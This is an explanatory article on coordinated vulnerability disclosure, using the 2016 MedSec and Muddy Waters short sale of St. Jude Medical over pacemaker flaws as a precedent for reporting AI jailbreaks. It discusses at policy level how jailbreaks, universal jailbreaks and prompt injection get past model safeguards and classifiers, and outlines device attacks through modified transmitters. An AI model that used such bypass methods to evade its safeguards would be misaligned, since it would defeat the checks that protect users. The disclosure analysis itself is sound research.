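# The 2016 St. Jude pacemaker disclosure as a precedent for reporting AI jailbreaks and model security flaws

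## How security flaws are reported, and what a jailbreak is

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in a product, usually first to the people who can fix it and later to everyone else. Security researchers and software companies fought for years over whom to tell about dangerous flaws in products people depend on, in what order, and how much to publish. They reached a rough compromise in which the researcher tells the company privately, waits a while for a fix, and then publishes. The security firm MedSec departed from this practice in 2016, when it did not tell the manufacturer St. Jude Medical about flaws in the company's heart devices before the flaws became public. AI companies now face the same questions about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, and they have not yet settled on an answer.

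The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC describes disclosure as a loop. Someone finds a flaw, then repeatedly decides what to do next and whom to tell, until no further action or notification is needed. The loop always involves a finder, the person or firm that discovers the flaw, and a vendor, the company that makes or runs the flawed product. They often disagree about these decisions, and CERT/CC concedes that it has found no single right answer in nearly three decades of this work.

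### Three ways to disclose

A finder can always keep quiet. CERT/CC considers this reasonable in many situations, such as when the product has reached the end of its life. A finder who decides to act has three main options.

The most discreet option is to report the flaw to the vendor and let the vendor decide what to do next. The argument for it is that users are safer when fewer people know about a flaw, because attackers cannot use one they don't know about. Vendors have other reasons to prefer it, including trade secrets and fear of bad press, according to CERT/CC. But if the vendor ignores the report, nothing forces a fix, and users keep relying on a product that at least one stranger knows how to attack. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a survey on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, attributes much of the appeal of immediate publication to finders' frustration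 with vendors that ignored or hid their reports. Nobody knows how often keeping a flaw secret works out well, because flaws that stay secret leave almost no data to study.

The opposite policy is immediate publication, or "full disclosure", in which the finder publishes all the details at once, typically with working demonstration code, and may not warn the vendor first. Its defenders argue that users have a right to know what they are exposed to, that other researchers need the details to check a claim, and that public pressure makes vendors act. But users may face attacks before any fix exists, and how much this harms them depends on whether they can act on the warning. In 2004 CERT/CC caused controversy just by advising people to use a different browser, and it now asks its readers to imagine the same advice about a phone, a car or a bank. Switching is even harder for a patient with an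 implanted device.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Unlike a purely private report, it has a deadline, after which the finder may publish even if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw. When things go well, users get a fix before attackers get the details. The deadline also prevents the vendor from keeping the flaw secret.

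The usual deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adds 30 days when a fix exists but few people have installed it. CERT/CC's default is 45 days. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests 30 days for online services that update continuously and 180 for complex embedded devices. The deadlines vary because fixes reach users in different ways. The operator of an online service can often fix it quickly for most customers, whereas an embedded device may need new firmware (its built-in software) or physical replacement.

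How much to publish is partly a separate choice. Under what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, the finder tells the public that a flaw exists and how to reduce the danger, but holds back the technical details that would help an attacker. Without those details, outsiders may be unable to confirm that the flaw is real.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the fullest recent official account of the process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

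The reporting process starts before anyone finds a flaw, with a policy on the vendor's website that tells researchers which systems they may test, what they must not do, and where to send a report. CISA wants the permitted scope to be as wide as possible because attackers ignore such limits, but it also wants researchers to go no further than they must to confirm a flaw. The report should contain at least a summary or demonstration of the flaw, and ideally an assessment of its impact.

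Even careful testing can expose a finder to anti-hacking laws, so vendors offer a **safe harbor**, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. CISA's sample wording also commits the vendor to making known that it authorised the work if a third party takes the researcher to court. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop reported. That policy binds prosecutors but doesn't stop companies from suing, so the vendor's own promise still matters.

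A vendor may not reply to a report, or a dozen vendors may have built the same faulty component into their products. In either case, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts the affected vendors, coordinates the fixes and their timing, and publishes an advisory. CISA offers a similar service and covers medical devices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, stress that under this arrangement no single vendor owns the flaw or can suppress it forever.

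Next the vendor has to confirm the flaw. CISA recommends acknowledging the report within about two or three business days, then checking whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do. The common measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit called FIRST maintains. Scores run from 0 to 10, and under the current versions 7.0 or more counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score that NVD assigns reflects the innate features of a flaw, but not whether attackers are using it or how much a given hospital or bank depends on the product. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10, which discourages secrecy.

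Both sides keep the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix, a period called the **embargo**. Its length is negotiable, and CISA gives two reasons for keeping it short. Attackers may discover the flaw independently, in which case secrecy helps only them, and a leak becomes more likely with each additional party that knows.

The fix may be a software update, a change of settings or some other protective measure. CISA advises vendors to let the finder check the fix, since the finder knows the flaw well, and to look for other flaws of the same type.

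The next step is the advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. It carries a **CVE** number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that each flaw gets one record so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same issue. By the catalogue's 25th anniversary, more than 400 organisations in 40 countries had joined the CVE Program to issue numbers. Infosecurity Magazine, in *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), reported 48,171 new entries for 2025 and cited a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. A vendor can skip the advisory and include the repair in a routine update, but customers are much less likely to install an update if they do not know that it closes a security hole. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts installation last, after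 the public announcement, because a fix protects nobody until it is on the device.

The advisory credits the finder by name if the finder agrees. Some vendors also pay finders through a **bug bounty** programme. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*, most bounty programmes still leave publication to the vendor's discretion, and some require a non-disclosure agreement (**NDA**), a contract that forbids the finder to discuss the findings. An NDA with no end date turns coordinated disclosure back into a private report, because the finder can no longer publish when the deadline passes. CISA tells vendors to avoid blanket agreements of this kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented how the spread of NDAs in bounty programmes is eroding the older disclosure norm.

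### Two kinds of flaw in an AI product

A chatbot combines a model with ordinary software, such as user accounts, databases, web pages and links to other programs. A mistake in that software might let one customer see another customer's conversations. This is a traditional security flaw, and the steps above apply to it with little change. A jailbreak can happen even when the software works correctly. The user words a request in an unusual way, and the model produces an answer that the vendor had tried to prevent.

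OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers (2025) covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. OpenAI also generally reserves CVE numbers for software it distributes and assigns none for problems on its own servers, so even a conventional flaw in a hosted chatbot may never appear in the public CVE catalogue.

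Other vendors make a similar distinction. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that policies treated traditional security flaws as in scope in 90% of cases and jailbreaks in 27%. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, was in scope in 71%. Thirty-six percent of the vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws of any kind.

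Reporting a weakness in a model is difficult partly because the weakness may have no clear owner. CERT/CC ran into this problem when it published a notice about classifiers, AI systems that sort inputs into categories. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard training method, is open to inputs crafted to make it misclassify. The inventors of the method cannot repair other people's products, and CERT/CC had no practical way to list everyone who had built on it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe the same pattern in today's general-purpose models, where a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. This is a main reason for the proposals to create a shared body to receive AI flaw reports.

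Safe harbor terms also need to be rewritten for AI. Testing for a jailbreak means asking a model for things its terms of use forbid, so a promise about "security research" may not cover it. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, published a separate safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Vendors that adopt it make the usual promise not to take legal action, and also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service.

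### Why developers expect jailbreaks to persist

Vendors layer several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who has access, and monitor use for abuse. Many of the arguments about jailbreaks concern another layer, the classifiers that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the basic problem in cybersecurity is that a defender who wants to find weaknesses in a company's code and an attacker who wants to exploit them may ask for the same thing. A vendor can set the classifier to block anything doubtful, and Anthropic does set such a "safety margin", but this also blocks harmless requests. A looser setting lets more dangerous requests through.

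In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It adds in a footnote that all software has flaws too, though these are generally easier to find and patch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, so that each unblocks only some specific behaviour, and to make a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of blocked requests, very expensive to produce. It uses monitoring to catch what gets through. Because narrow and universal jailbreaks differ so much in the harm they can do, Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, a rough counterpart to CVSS.

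The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from many developers, found weaknesses in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These results support the claim that some jailbreaks are inevitable, which companies that sell models have an obvious interest in making. AISI also measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The effort required can therefore rise a great deal while jailbreaks remain possible.

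It does not rise everywhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. They also reject Google's position that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort, because some methods let a vendor block a whole class of them from a few examples. If they are right, the inevitability of jailbreaks is a poor excuse for leaving a reported one unfixed. A vendor can usually block a jailbreak it knows about but cannot promise that a slight variation will fail, which makes it harder to say when an embargo should end. Publishing too early is dangerous because anyone who reads a powerful jailbreak can try it on a model whose vendor has not yet responded.

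### How implanted heart devices communicate

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses that keep the heart beating at a suitable rate. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for a life-threatening rhythm and delivers much stronger shocks to correct it. Both exchange data wirelessly, by radio or over a very short-range link, because a cable socket would require a break in the skin, as *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* explains. Clinic staff use a dedicated computer, called the programmer, to read the implant and change its settings. At home, a bedside transmitter (St. Jude's is the Merlin@home) collects data from the implant, usually while the patient sleeps, and sends it to a network where a physician can review it, as Mintz's *St. Jude Cybersecurity Vulnerability Extended to Provider-Owned Devices* (2017) describes. The transmitter is meant for monitoring, and treatment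 commands are meant to come from the programmer.

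## August 2016: a short seller publishes MedSec's pacemaker findings

Robert Bryan, a former hedge-fund portfolio manager, founded MedSec in 2015. The company spent about 18 months studying heart devices from four manufacturers and earned no revenue in that time. It examined every part of St. Jude's system, from the implants to the network behind them. It bought the transmitters second-hand, often from online sellers, and obtained the programmers through a partnership with a licensed physician. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy* reported that MedSec judged St. Jude's products by far the most vulnerable of the four.

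### The deal with Muddy Waters

Research of this kind costs a lot and is hard to sell. Device makers, unlike banks, rarely hire expensive security consultants, according to Bloomberg's *US hacking firm teams up with short seller* (2016), and a finder who reports a flaw to the vendor gets public credit and at best a small bounty. In May 2016 MedSec proposed another way to get paid in an email to Carson Block, who ran the investment firm Muddy Waters Capital. Muddy Waters would bet against St. Jude's shares and then publish MedSec's findings.

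Block was a well-known short seller. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them to the lender. Block's accusations could move share prices a lot. Some years earlier he had publicly accused Sino-Forest, then worth $6 billion, of fraudulent accounting, and the company later filed for bankruptcy protection.

Muddy Waters licensed MedSec's research and hired the firm as a consultant. The HIPAA Journal's *St. Jude Medical Sues Muddy Waters/MedSec; FDA to Investigate Allegations* reports that MedSec received a consultancy fee and a share of any profits in return. MedSec would earn more the further St. Jude's shares fell, and could lose money after its research costs if they didn't fall. Muddy Waters declined to reveal the size of its bet. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News,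 that the income would help pay for security technology the firm was developing.

### What the report claimed and what it left out

Muddy Waters published a 34-page report on 25 August 2016 and announced its short position at the same time. The report, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, says MedSec had demonstrated two kinds of attack. One made an implant malfunction, apparently by pacing the heart at a dangerous rate in some cases. The other drained its battery, which would most harm patients who depend on the device for every heartbeat. Muddy Waters blamed a lack of basic protections such as encryption and authentication. Without authentication, an implant cannot reliably tell a genuine transmitter from an impostor, so an attacker could use the monitoring link to interfere with treatment. The report put the range at roughly 50 feet and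 said an attack could in theory reach a very large number of patients.

Muddy Waters saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would have to recall its pacemakers, defibrillators and cardiac resynchronisation devices, stop selling them, and spend at least two years repairing the whole system. These three types of implant had brought in about $2.5 billion of St. Jude's $5.5 billion revenue in 2015, or 46%. Muddy Waters based its two-year estimate on conversations with unnamed industry experts. MedSec hadn't tested the resynchronisation devices. Muddy Waters assumed that they had similar flaws because they worked with the same transmitter, and conceded that they would not need a recall if this was wrong. The FDA also uses the word "recall" for corrections made in place, such as new firmware, so even a recall would not necessarily have halted sales. The evidence of security flaws therefore supported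 the need for a repair much more strongly than it supported a forecast that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue.

Muddy Waters said it had withheld and redacted technical information that would give attackers a roadmap. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) disputes this in a footnote, describing the report as 34 pages of detailed instructions, down to the equipment to buy. That is an exaggeration, since the entire document was 34 pages, including the investment case, and the footnote cites only eight of them. The report did discuss some of the transmitter's weaknesses quite specifically, but SecurityWeek found the technical information too limited for outsiders to verify the claims easily. Limited disclosure usually has this drawback, and it mattered more here because investors had to react within hours.

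The report also said that Muddy Waters was providing a version to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Accounts differ on when the agencies received it. Roberts (2016) wrote in *The Ethics of Short Selling Cyber Victims* that Muddy Waters told the FDA before going public. Bone told the Washington Post that neither agency knew about the report until the day it was published (*Hackers profit by betting against insecure companies on Wall Street*, Daily Herald reprint). Bone's version is more credible, because she had good reason to mention earlier notice if MedSec had given it.

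### Why MedSec bypassed St. Jude

Bone said MedSec did not report the flaws to St. Jude privately because she expected the company to bury the report. She told Bloomberg that she feared "hush litigation", a lawsuit to silence MedSec while patients remained unaware of the danger. She and Muddy Waters both cited a 2014 DHS inquiry as evidence of the company's attitude.

That inquiry supports them less than they suggested. *U.S. government probes medical devices for possible cyber flaws* (Finkle, 2014) reported that DHS was investigating about two dozen cases of suspected flaws. They involved several manufacturers, including Medtronic, which also makes implantable heart devices, and Hospira, which makes infusion pumps. The reviews were meant to help fix the suspected flaws and did not imply that a company had done anything wrong. Finkle's sources knew of no attacks on patients. Nothing in the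 story suggests that St. Jude had ignored or threatened a researcher.

MedSec's own test results gave it a better argument. The DHS inquiry drew partly on the work of the hacker Barnaby Jack, who had said he could break into the wireless link between implants and bedside monitors. St. Jude therefore had at least two years' warning that people were worried about this part of its system. MedSec believed that the company had since sent a software update to some transmitters, with little effect. It also believed that units built in 2016 had the same types of flaw. If MedSec was right, St. Jude had responded poorly to an earlier warning, but that doesn't mean it would have suppressed a new one backed by working demonstrations.

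MedSec did not contact St. Jude first, so it never learned how the company would have responded. Star Tribune's *St. Jude stock tumbles as report questions company's cybersecurity* (2016) noted that St. Jude had a disclosure programme with a dedicated email address and promised a reply from an expert within 10 business days. That is slower than the two or three days CISA now recommends, but on paper the channel worked. MedSec could also have gone to DHS, which already handled such cases, or to the FDA. Kevin Fu, a University of Michigan professor who had taken device flaws to the FDA himself, questioned why it had not. St. Jude would have found it much harder to bury a report made to a government agency.

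There was also no emergency that ruled out waiting. Muddy Waters said in its report that it was "unaware of any imminent threat to patient safety", and Bone told Bloomberg that St. Jude should have time to act because her team had needed months to find and exploit the flaws. Her reasoning is in some tension with the report's claim that low-level hackers could exploit key flaws. They can both be true if the flaws were hard to find but easy to exploit afterwards. Muddy Waters, which had no background in cybersecurity, said it had reproduced important parts of the attacks in-house. But if the flaws were easy to exploit once known, keeping them secret until they were fixed was especially valuable.

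About three months passed between MedSec's email to Block and publication, which is close to the standard 90-day embargo. MedSec could have reported the flaws to St. Jude in May, set a deadline, and published on the same day in August if the company did nothing. Patients would have learned of the risk no later than they did. MedSec would mainly have lost the trade, since St. Jude could have used the three months to announce the problem and a fix before Muddy Waters published.

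### The short sale, worked through

St. Jude's shares lost more than 8% within 90 minutes of the news. At their lowest that day, they were down about 10% (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). They closed at $77.82, down 5%. Trading stopped for a while the following afternoon and resumed after St. Jude published a rebuttal (SecurityWeek, *St. Jude Refutes Medical Device Vulnerability Claims*). Most analysts sided with the company and thought the sell-off unwarranted (Pedersen, 2016, *St. Jude dubs cybersecurity allegations 'false and misleading' and MW responds*). By 6 September the closing price was $78.90, still about 4% below its level before the report (Banerjee, Reuters).

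Suppose a short seller borrowed 1,000 shares and sold them at $81.90 each, for a total of $81,900. The seller's profit or loss depends on when they buy the shares back. The figures below leave out borrowing fees.

| Date of buying back | Price per share | Result on 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point on 25 August | about $73.70 | gain of about $8,200 |
| Close on 25 August | $77.82 | gain of about $4,100 |
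| Close on 6 September | $78.90 | gain of about $3,000 |
| Abbott takeover at $85 | $85.00 | loss of about $3,100 |

The last row reflects St. Jude's agreement in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, or about $85 a share in cash and stock. When a takeover closes, a short seller who has not bought back the shares owes the lender whatever the buyer pays for them. Anyone who shorted St. Jude at $81.90 and held on until closing would therefore lose money, even if all the claims about the pacemakers were true. The exact loss also depended on Abbott's share price, because part of the payment was in Abbott stock. SC Magazine's *MedSec goes its own way with medical device flaw* put St. Jude's shares 7.4% below the bid after the first day, which implies an offer worth about $84 at that point and a loss of about $2,100.

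The short could pay off in two ways. Muddy Waters could buy back the shares quickly while investors were still alarmed, or the report could frighten Abbott into abandoning the deal or demanding a lower price. Investors took the second possibility more seriously after the report, and the gap between St. Jude's share price and the $85 offer grew from about $3 to about $7. Yet Abbott said it would keep working to complete the purchase, and some investors thought the deal was safe, according to Bloomberg's *The New Short*. Because the offer was pulling the share price back up, Muddy Waters had a financial reason to make the danger sound as serious as possible from the first day. Confirming the flaws slowly and carefully would have earned it little if the takeover closed anyway.

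### Whether the trade was legal

US law has no specific rule against trading on a security flaw that the trader or the trader's partner has discovered. Chris Wysopal, chief technology officer of the security firm Veracode, told the Washington Post that no regulation covered the activity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, declined to comment on the deal.

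Insider trading law, the most obvious law to consider here, generally requires someone to break a duty of trust, as Mitts and Talley explain. An executive who sells shares before announcing bad news breaks a duty to shareholders, and a lawyer who trades on a client's secrets breaks one to the client. MedSec found the information itself, and did not work for St. Jude or for anyone who had entrusted it with the company's secrets.

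The SEC has tried to extend securities fraud to outsiders who obtain information by deception. *SEC v. Dorozhko* concerned a man accused of hacking into a computer network to read a company's earnings report early. In 2009, a federal appeals court said that posing as someone else to get in would be deceptive, but it was unsure whether exploiting a software weakness would be, since that might be "mere theft". The trial court never settled the point, because the defendant's lawyer lost contact with him and the SEC won without a trial. The theory seems to fit MedSec even less well, because MedSec studied devices in its possession and did not need to steal a confidential document.

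The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, does not require a breach of duty, but it does require access to a computer without authorisation. In a civil suit, a victim can usually recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but other losses count only if they result from an interruption of service. A company whose shares fall after someone exposes a flaw would probably recover nothing for the drop in share price.

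Whether the flaw is real matters more than any of these rules, because market manipulation involves putting inaccurate information into the market. Publishing a real flaw is lawful, but knowingly spreading a false one may not be. Mitts and Talley conclude that a team that finds a real flaw, trades on it and then exposes it would "face little scrutiny under current law". St. Jude's lawsuit accordingly accused Muddy Waters and MedSec of spreading false information to manipulate the share price, and the dispute shifted to whether their claims were accurate.

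Mitts and Talley think the law is too lenient here. Investors who research a company usually learn facts that exist whether or not anyone looks. But a hacker who exposes a flaw partly creates the harm, they argue, because the flaw might otherwise have stayed undetected for years, and publication shows less skilled attackers where to look. If a trader works with the hacker, the expected profit helps pay for the hacking. They are less concerned when a trader learns of a flaw independently, because the trader's profits then fund no hacking, and the trades may even alert the company by moving its share price.

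This argument is persuasive for obscure flaws but weaker for obvious ones. If an attacker would soon have found the same flaw, exposing it brings the danger forward only a little and may prevent an attack. Mitts and Talley accept that such trading can reveal useful information. They suggest a general ban with an exemption for profits up to a fixed limit, which would work like a bounty. Above the limit, traders would have to tell the company and the market before trading further. They admit this would be difficult to introduce under current law.

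### How common such trading is

If people who find security flaws often sold their discoveries to traders, unusual bets should appear before bad cybersecurity news. Mitts and Talley looked for such bets in the market for put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. They started with 4,580 data breaches from 2010 to 2015, matched 145 to public companies, and had enough trading data to use about 50 of those. They compared each breached company with similar companies in the same industry over the two months before the announcement.

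Traders held more put options on the breached companies and traded them more heavily. In the comparison that matched companies on all the available characteristics, the logarithm of trading volume was 1.28 higher for the breached companies. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in such work, trading volume was about 3.6 times as high and the number of contracts outstanding was about double. Mitts and Talley report 79% more trading, but they calculated that figure by dividing one logarithm by another, which does not give a percentage.

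A second test, which compared each company with its own past as well as with its peers, gave smaller differences of roughly 26% to 43%. In that test, the gap in volume seems to come from a fall in trading at the unaffected companies rather than a rise at the breached ones. This makes the volume result weaker evidence that someone was buying options on secret knowledge.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't identify the traders. Mitts and Talley acknowledge that employees who knew about a breach could produce the same results, and other research suggests that some insiders do trade on such knowledge. According to Mondaq's *Data regarding insider trading ahead of cyber breach announcements*, Lin, Sapp, Rees Ulmer and Parsa studied 258 breach announcements from 2011 to 2016 and found that insiders who sold shares outside any regular trading programme avoided significant losses. Amir, Levi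 and Livne found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed cyberattack when state law clearly required them to report it, which suggests that outside hackers don't do all the trading.

These studies also concern breaches, in which someone has already accessed a company's data, whereas MedSec had found a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited. The studies show that people profit from early knowledge of cybersecurity news, but provide almost no evidence on how often finders team up with short sellers. In response to Mitts and Talley, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine doubted that the strategy was very lucrative, because breaches tend not to hurt share prices that much, though he noted that it at least wasn't blatantly illegal. St. Jude's 5% fall is consistent with that doubt, since the claim was of potentially lethal flaws and few companies sell products in which a flaw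 would sound as frightening.

### The ethical dispute

Bone argued that patients had a right to know about risks inside their bodies, and that MedSec had told them what St. Jude would not. Block accused St. Jude of putting profits ahead of security, in a statement quoted by MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem*. RealClearHealth's opinion piece *MedSec and St. Jude* (2016) conceded that MedSec had "skirted a fine line" but put the blame squarely on St. Jude.

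The right to know about the flaws was of limited value to patients, who could not replace their implants and found conflicting advice when they looked for it. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, recommended that his patients unplug their home transmitters, while the FDA told patients to keep using the devices as their doctors had instructed. Unplugging had a medical drawback, because it ended monitoring between visits. Fu said he had reported flaws to the FDA in the past partly to avoid alarming patients unnecessarily.

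Joshua Corman, founder of the volunteer safety group I Am the Cavalry, worried more about the precedent. He feared that if other finders went to Wall Street first, companies would learn of flaws at the same moment as attackers and have to rush out a fix while patients were exposed. He also expected manufacturers to start treating honest researchers as opportunists, after years of work to build trust between them. Slashdot's *The Big Short* quotes him as saying that if MedSec's goal was safety, its execution was poor. Suzanne Schwartz, who led the FDA's work on device cybersecurity, said the agency did not consider this type of disclosure helpful to the security of medical devices. The researcher Kenn White called the deal "pure naked greed", according to Techdirt's *Security Startup MedSec Shorts St. Jude Medical Stock To Punish It*.

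The main problem with MedSec's fee was that it depended on how far the shares fell. Bug bounties also pay finders, and few people mind, but a bounty pays for a report that helps the vendor fix the flaw. MedSec earned nothing extra if St. Jude repaired the devices quickly, and it gained from any exaggeration that investors believed. Ken Hoyme, a device-security expert who had led the development of a remote monitoring system for a competitor of St. Jude, found nothing infeasible in the Muddy Waters report, but said it presented the findings in the way that would push the stock down as far as possible. Robert Graham, who ran the firm Errata Security, went further and said the report contained "outright lies".

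The best case for the trade comes from people who had tried reporting flaws privately. Nate Paul, a researcher with type 1 diabetes, had reported flaws in insulin pumps and other medical devices to manufacturers and the government. He told Bloomberg that in the vast majority of cases, his reports did not lead to the action he thought was warranted. Executives notice a falling share price, and Paul expected the St. Jude trade to push technology companies into offering larger bounties. The largest at the time paid about $200,000. Billy Rios, another device researcher, took neither side but told manufacturers that their security should not depend on "the goodwill of strangers".

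Paul's experience justifies public pressure after a private report has failed, but it is a much weaker defence of MedSec, which skipped the private report. The threat of further short selling also had little visible effect on manufacturers at first. Within about a week, Rios and his business partner Jonathan Butts had received more than 40 inquiries about the trade from hedge funds and other investors. Butts said that none came from a device maker or a hospital asking for help with its security.

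## St. Jude's denial, the competing tests and the lawsuit

St. Jude denied the claims on the day Muddy Waters published them. Its chief technology officer, Phil Ebeling, called the allegations "absolutely untrue" but did not name specific errors, as Fortune (2016) noted. The company had no advance warning of the findings, so it is very unlikely to have tested them by then.

### The rebuttal of 26 August

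The next day St. Jude Medical (2016) published a longer statement calling the report "false and misleading". The company said most of MedSec's observations applied to older versions of the Merlin@home transmitter that had missed an update. Transmitters in active use updated automatically, and one that had been offline would update when it reconnected.

The company also rejected the claim that an attacker could drain a battery from 50 feet away. It said the radio link reaches only about 7 feet once a device is implanted, and that draining the battery would take hundreds of hours of continuous signals. By its account, the patient would have to stay still for days with the attacker close by, and the implant would vibrate to warn of a low battery.

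The last main objection concerned a photograph of a programmer's screen. Muddy Waters had presented its red warnings as signs that an attack had made an implant malfunction. St. Jude said the warnings meant only that the device's leads, the wires that normally connect it to the heart, were not attached. The device was pacing correctly at the programmed 40 beats a minute.

St. Jude's objection to the screenshot was its strongest, and outside researchers soon backed it up. Its other objections left a lot unanswered. If "the majority" of the observations applied to older transmitters, some presumably applied to current ones, as Muddy Waters quickly pointed out. A shorter range makes an attack harder, but it doesn't affect whether an implant would accept a stranger's commands. St. Jude also cited an international security certification, but this covered Merlin.net, the network that handles patients'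 data, while MedSec's main complaint was about the radio link to the implant.

The statement reassured investors. St. Jude's shares had fallen another 3% that Friday before trading stopped, but they recovered the day's loss afterwards, according to Newmarker's *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* (2016).

### Muddy Waters' answer and the video

Muddy Waters published a second report on 29 August. Its summary, Muddy Waters Research's *STJ*, described St. Jude's rebuttal as about 20% substance and 80% "fluff" and repeated the call for a recall. Part of the new report analysed St. Jude's wording for "deceptive indicators" (Fierce Biotech, 2016), but a company's wording is poor evidence about the security of its pacemakers.

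Muddy Waters and MedSec also released a video that they said showed a pacemaker crashing under attack. St. Jude Medical replied on 30 August that the video showed "a security feature, not a flaw". The company said that when a device detects something unexpected, it enters a safe mode and keeps treating the patient with safe settings. It added that some models also stop communicating by radio for a while, which can make a working device seem to have failed. Even on this account, an outsider could apparently cut off a device's radio contact for a time. That is much less serious than stopping a pacemaker, but a doctor might still want to know about it.

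In the same reply, St. Jude listed its system's protections and said the home transmitter had no built-in commands for changing a patient's treatment. This claim mattered more than the argument about the video because someone with the right equipment could test it.

### What the Michigan researchers tested

Also on 30 August, the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) reported the results of the first outside test. The team included Kevin Fu, who had already questioned MedSec's decision not to go to the government, and the cardiologist Thomas Crawford. They tested the screenshot Muddy Waters had published because they had access only to its published material.

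*Correlation is Not Causation* (Fu, 2016) describes how the researchers tried to produce the same screen on a working defibrillator without causing a malfunction. Two of the three alerts appeared because the device was not connected to heart tissue, and harmless electrical noise set off the third. Meanwhile, the researchers measured the device's pulses and found that it was still pacing at 40 beats a minute, as programmed. When they fed it an artificial signal of 60 beats a minute, it detected 60. Fu said that treating the alerts as evidence of an attack was like blaming hackers after forgetting to plug in your keyboard.

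The experiment showed that a healthy device can produce the screen, so the screen does not prove a malfunction. It could not show that MedSec's device had been healthy, and it did not address the battery attack. Fu called the report inconclusive but said, "We're not saying the report is false." A version of the announcement on the blog Secure Medicine (2016) was harsher, using the words "hyperbolic" and "sloppy", but it also quoted Fu's colleague Denis Foo Kune as saying that "there still could be security problems".

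The researchers said they had no financial relationship with Muddy Waters, MedSec or St. Jude, though Fu and Foo Kune had professional interests in the field as co-founders of a medical-device security startup. Because they were independent, they also lacked access to the details behind Muddy Waters' claims. Muddy Waters responded that an inconclusive result was no surprise, since it had deliberately withheld those details to avoid helping hackers, according to NetSec.news.

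### What Bishop Fox tested

The security consultancy Bishop Fox had the access that Michigan lacked. Muddy Waters' lawyers hired it after St. Jude sued, and its findings became the defendants' main technical evidence. According to *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (Livitt, 2016), Livitt, a partner at the firm, worked with a colleague who was also a licensed physician and with four outside specialists. They spent 26 to 29 September at MedSec's offices in Miami, and Livitt returned with another colleague on 17 October.

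The team repeated MedSec's experiments and did not look for other flaws. MedSec supplied every device and gave the instructions in writing or, where no written ones existed, orally. Livitt presents this as a way of staying impartial. The approach could show whether the attacks worked as MedSec described, but it was poorly suited to finding out whether MedSec had picked unrepresentative devices. As a partial safeguard, the team repeated one attack with a second transmitter after checking that its tamper-evident seal was intact.

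The testers used modified transmitters to send shock commands to a defibrillator, switch off its treatment functions and drain its battery. Livitt concluded that the defendants' statements about security were "by and large, accurate". St. Jude had said in its complaint that the home transmitter could not change treatment settings, which Livitt called "demonstrably false". St. Jude had made a narrower claim in August, that the transmitter had no built-in commands of this kind. That may well have been true, but the lack of built-in commands offered little protection if an attacker could modify the transmitter.

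The tests also weakened the argument about outdated equipment. In one demonstration, MedSec used a transmitter that it said had received a software update two days earlier. Bishop Fox took MedSec's word for the date and repeated the attack using a transmitter with a different software version.

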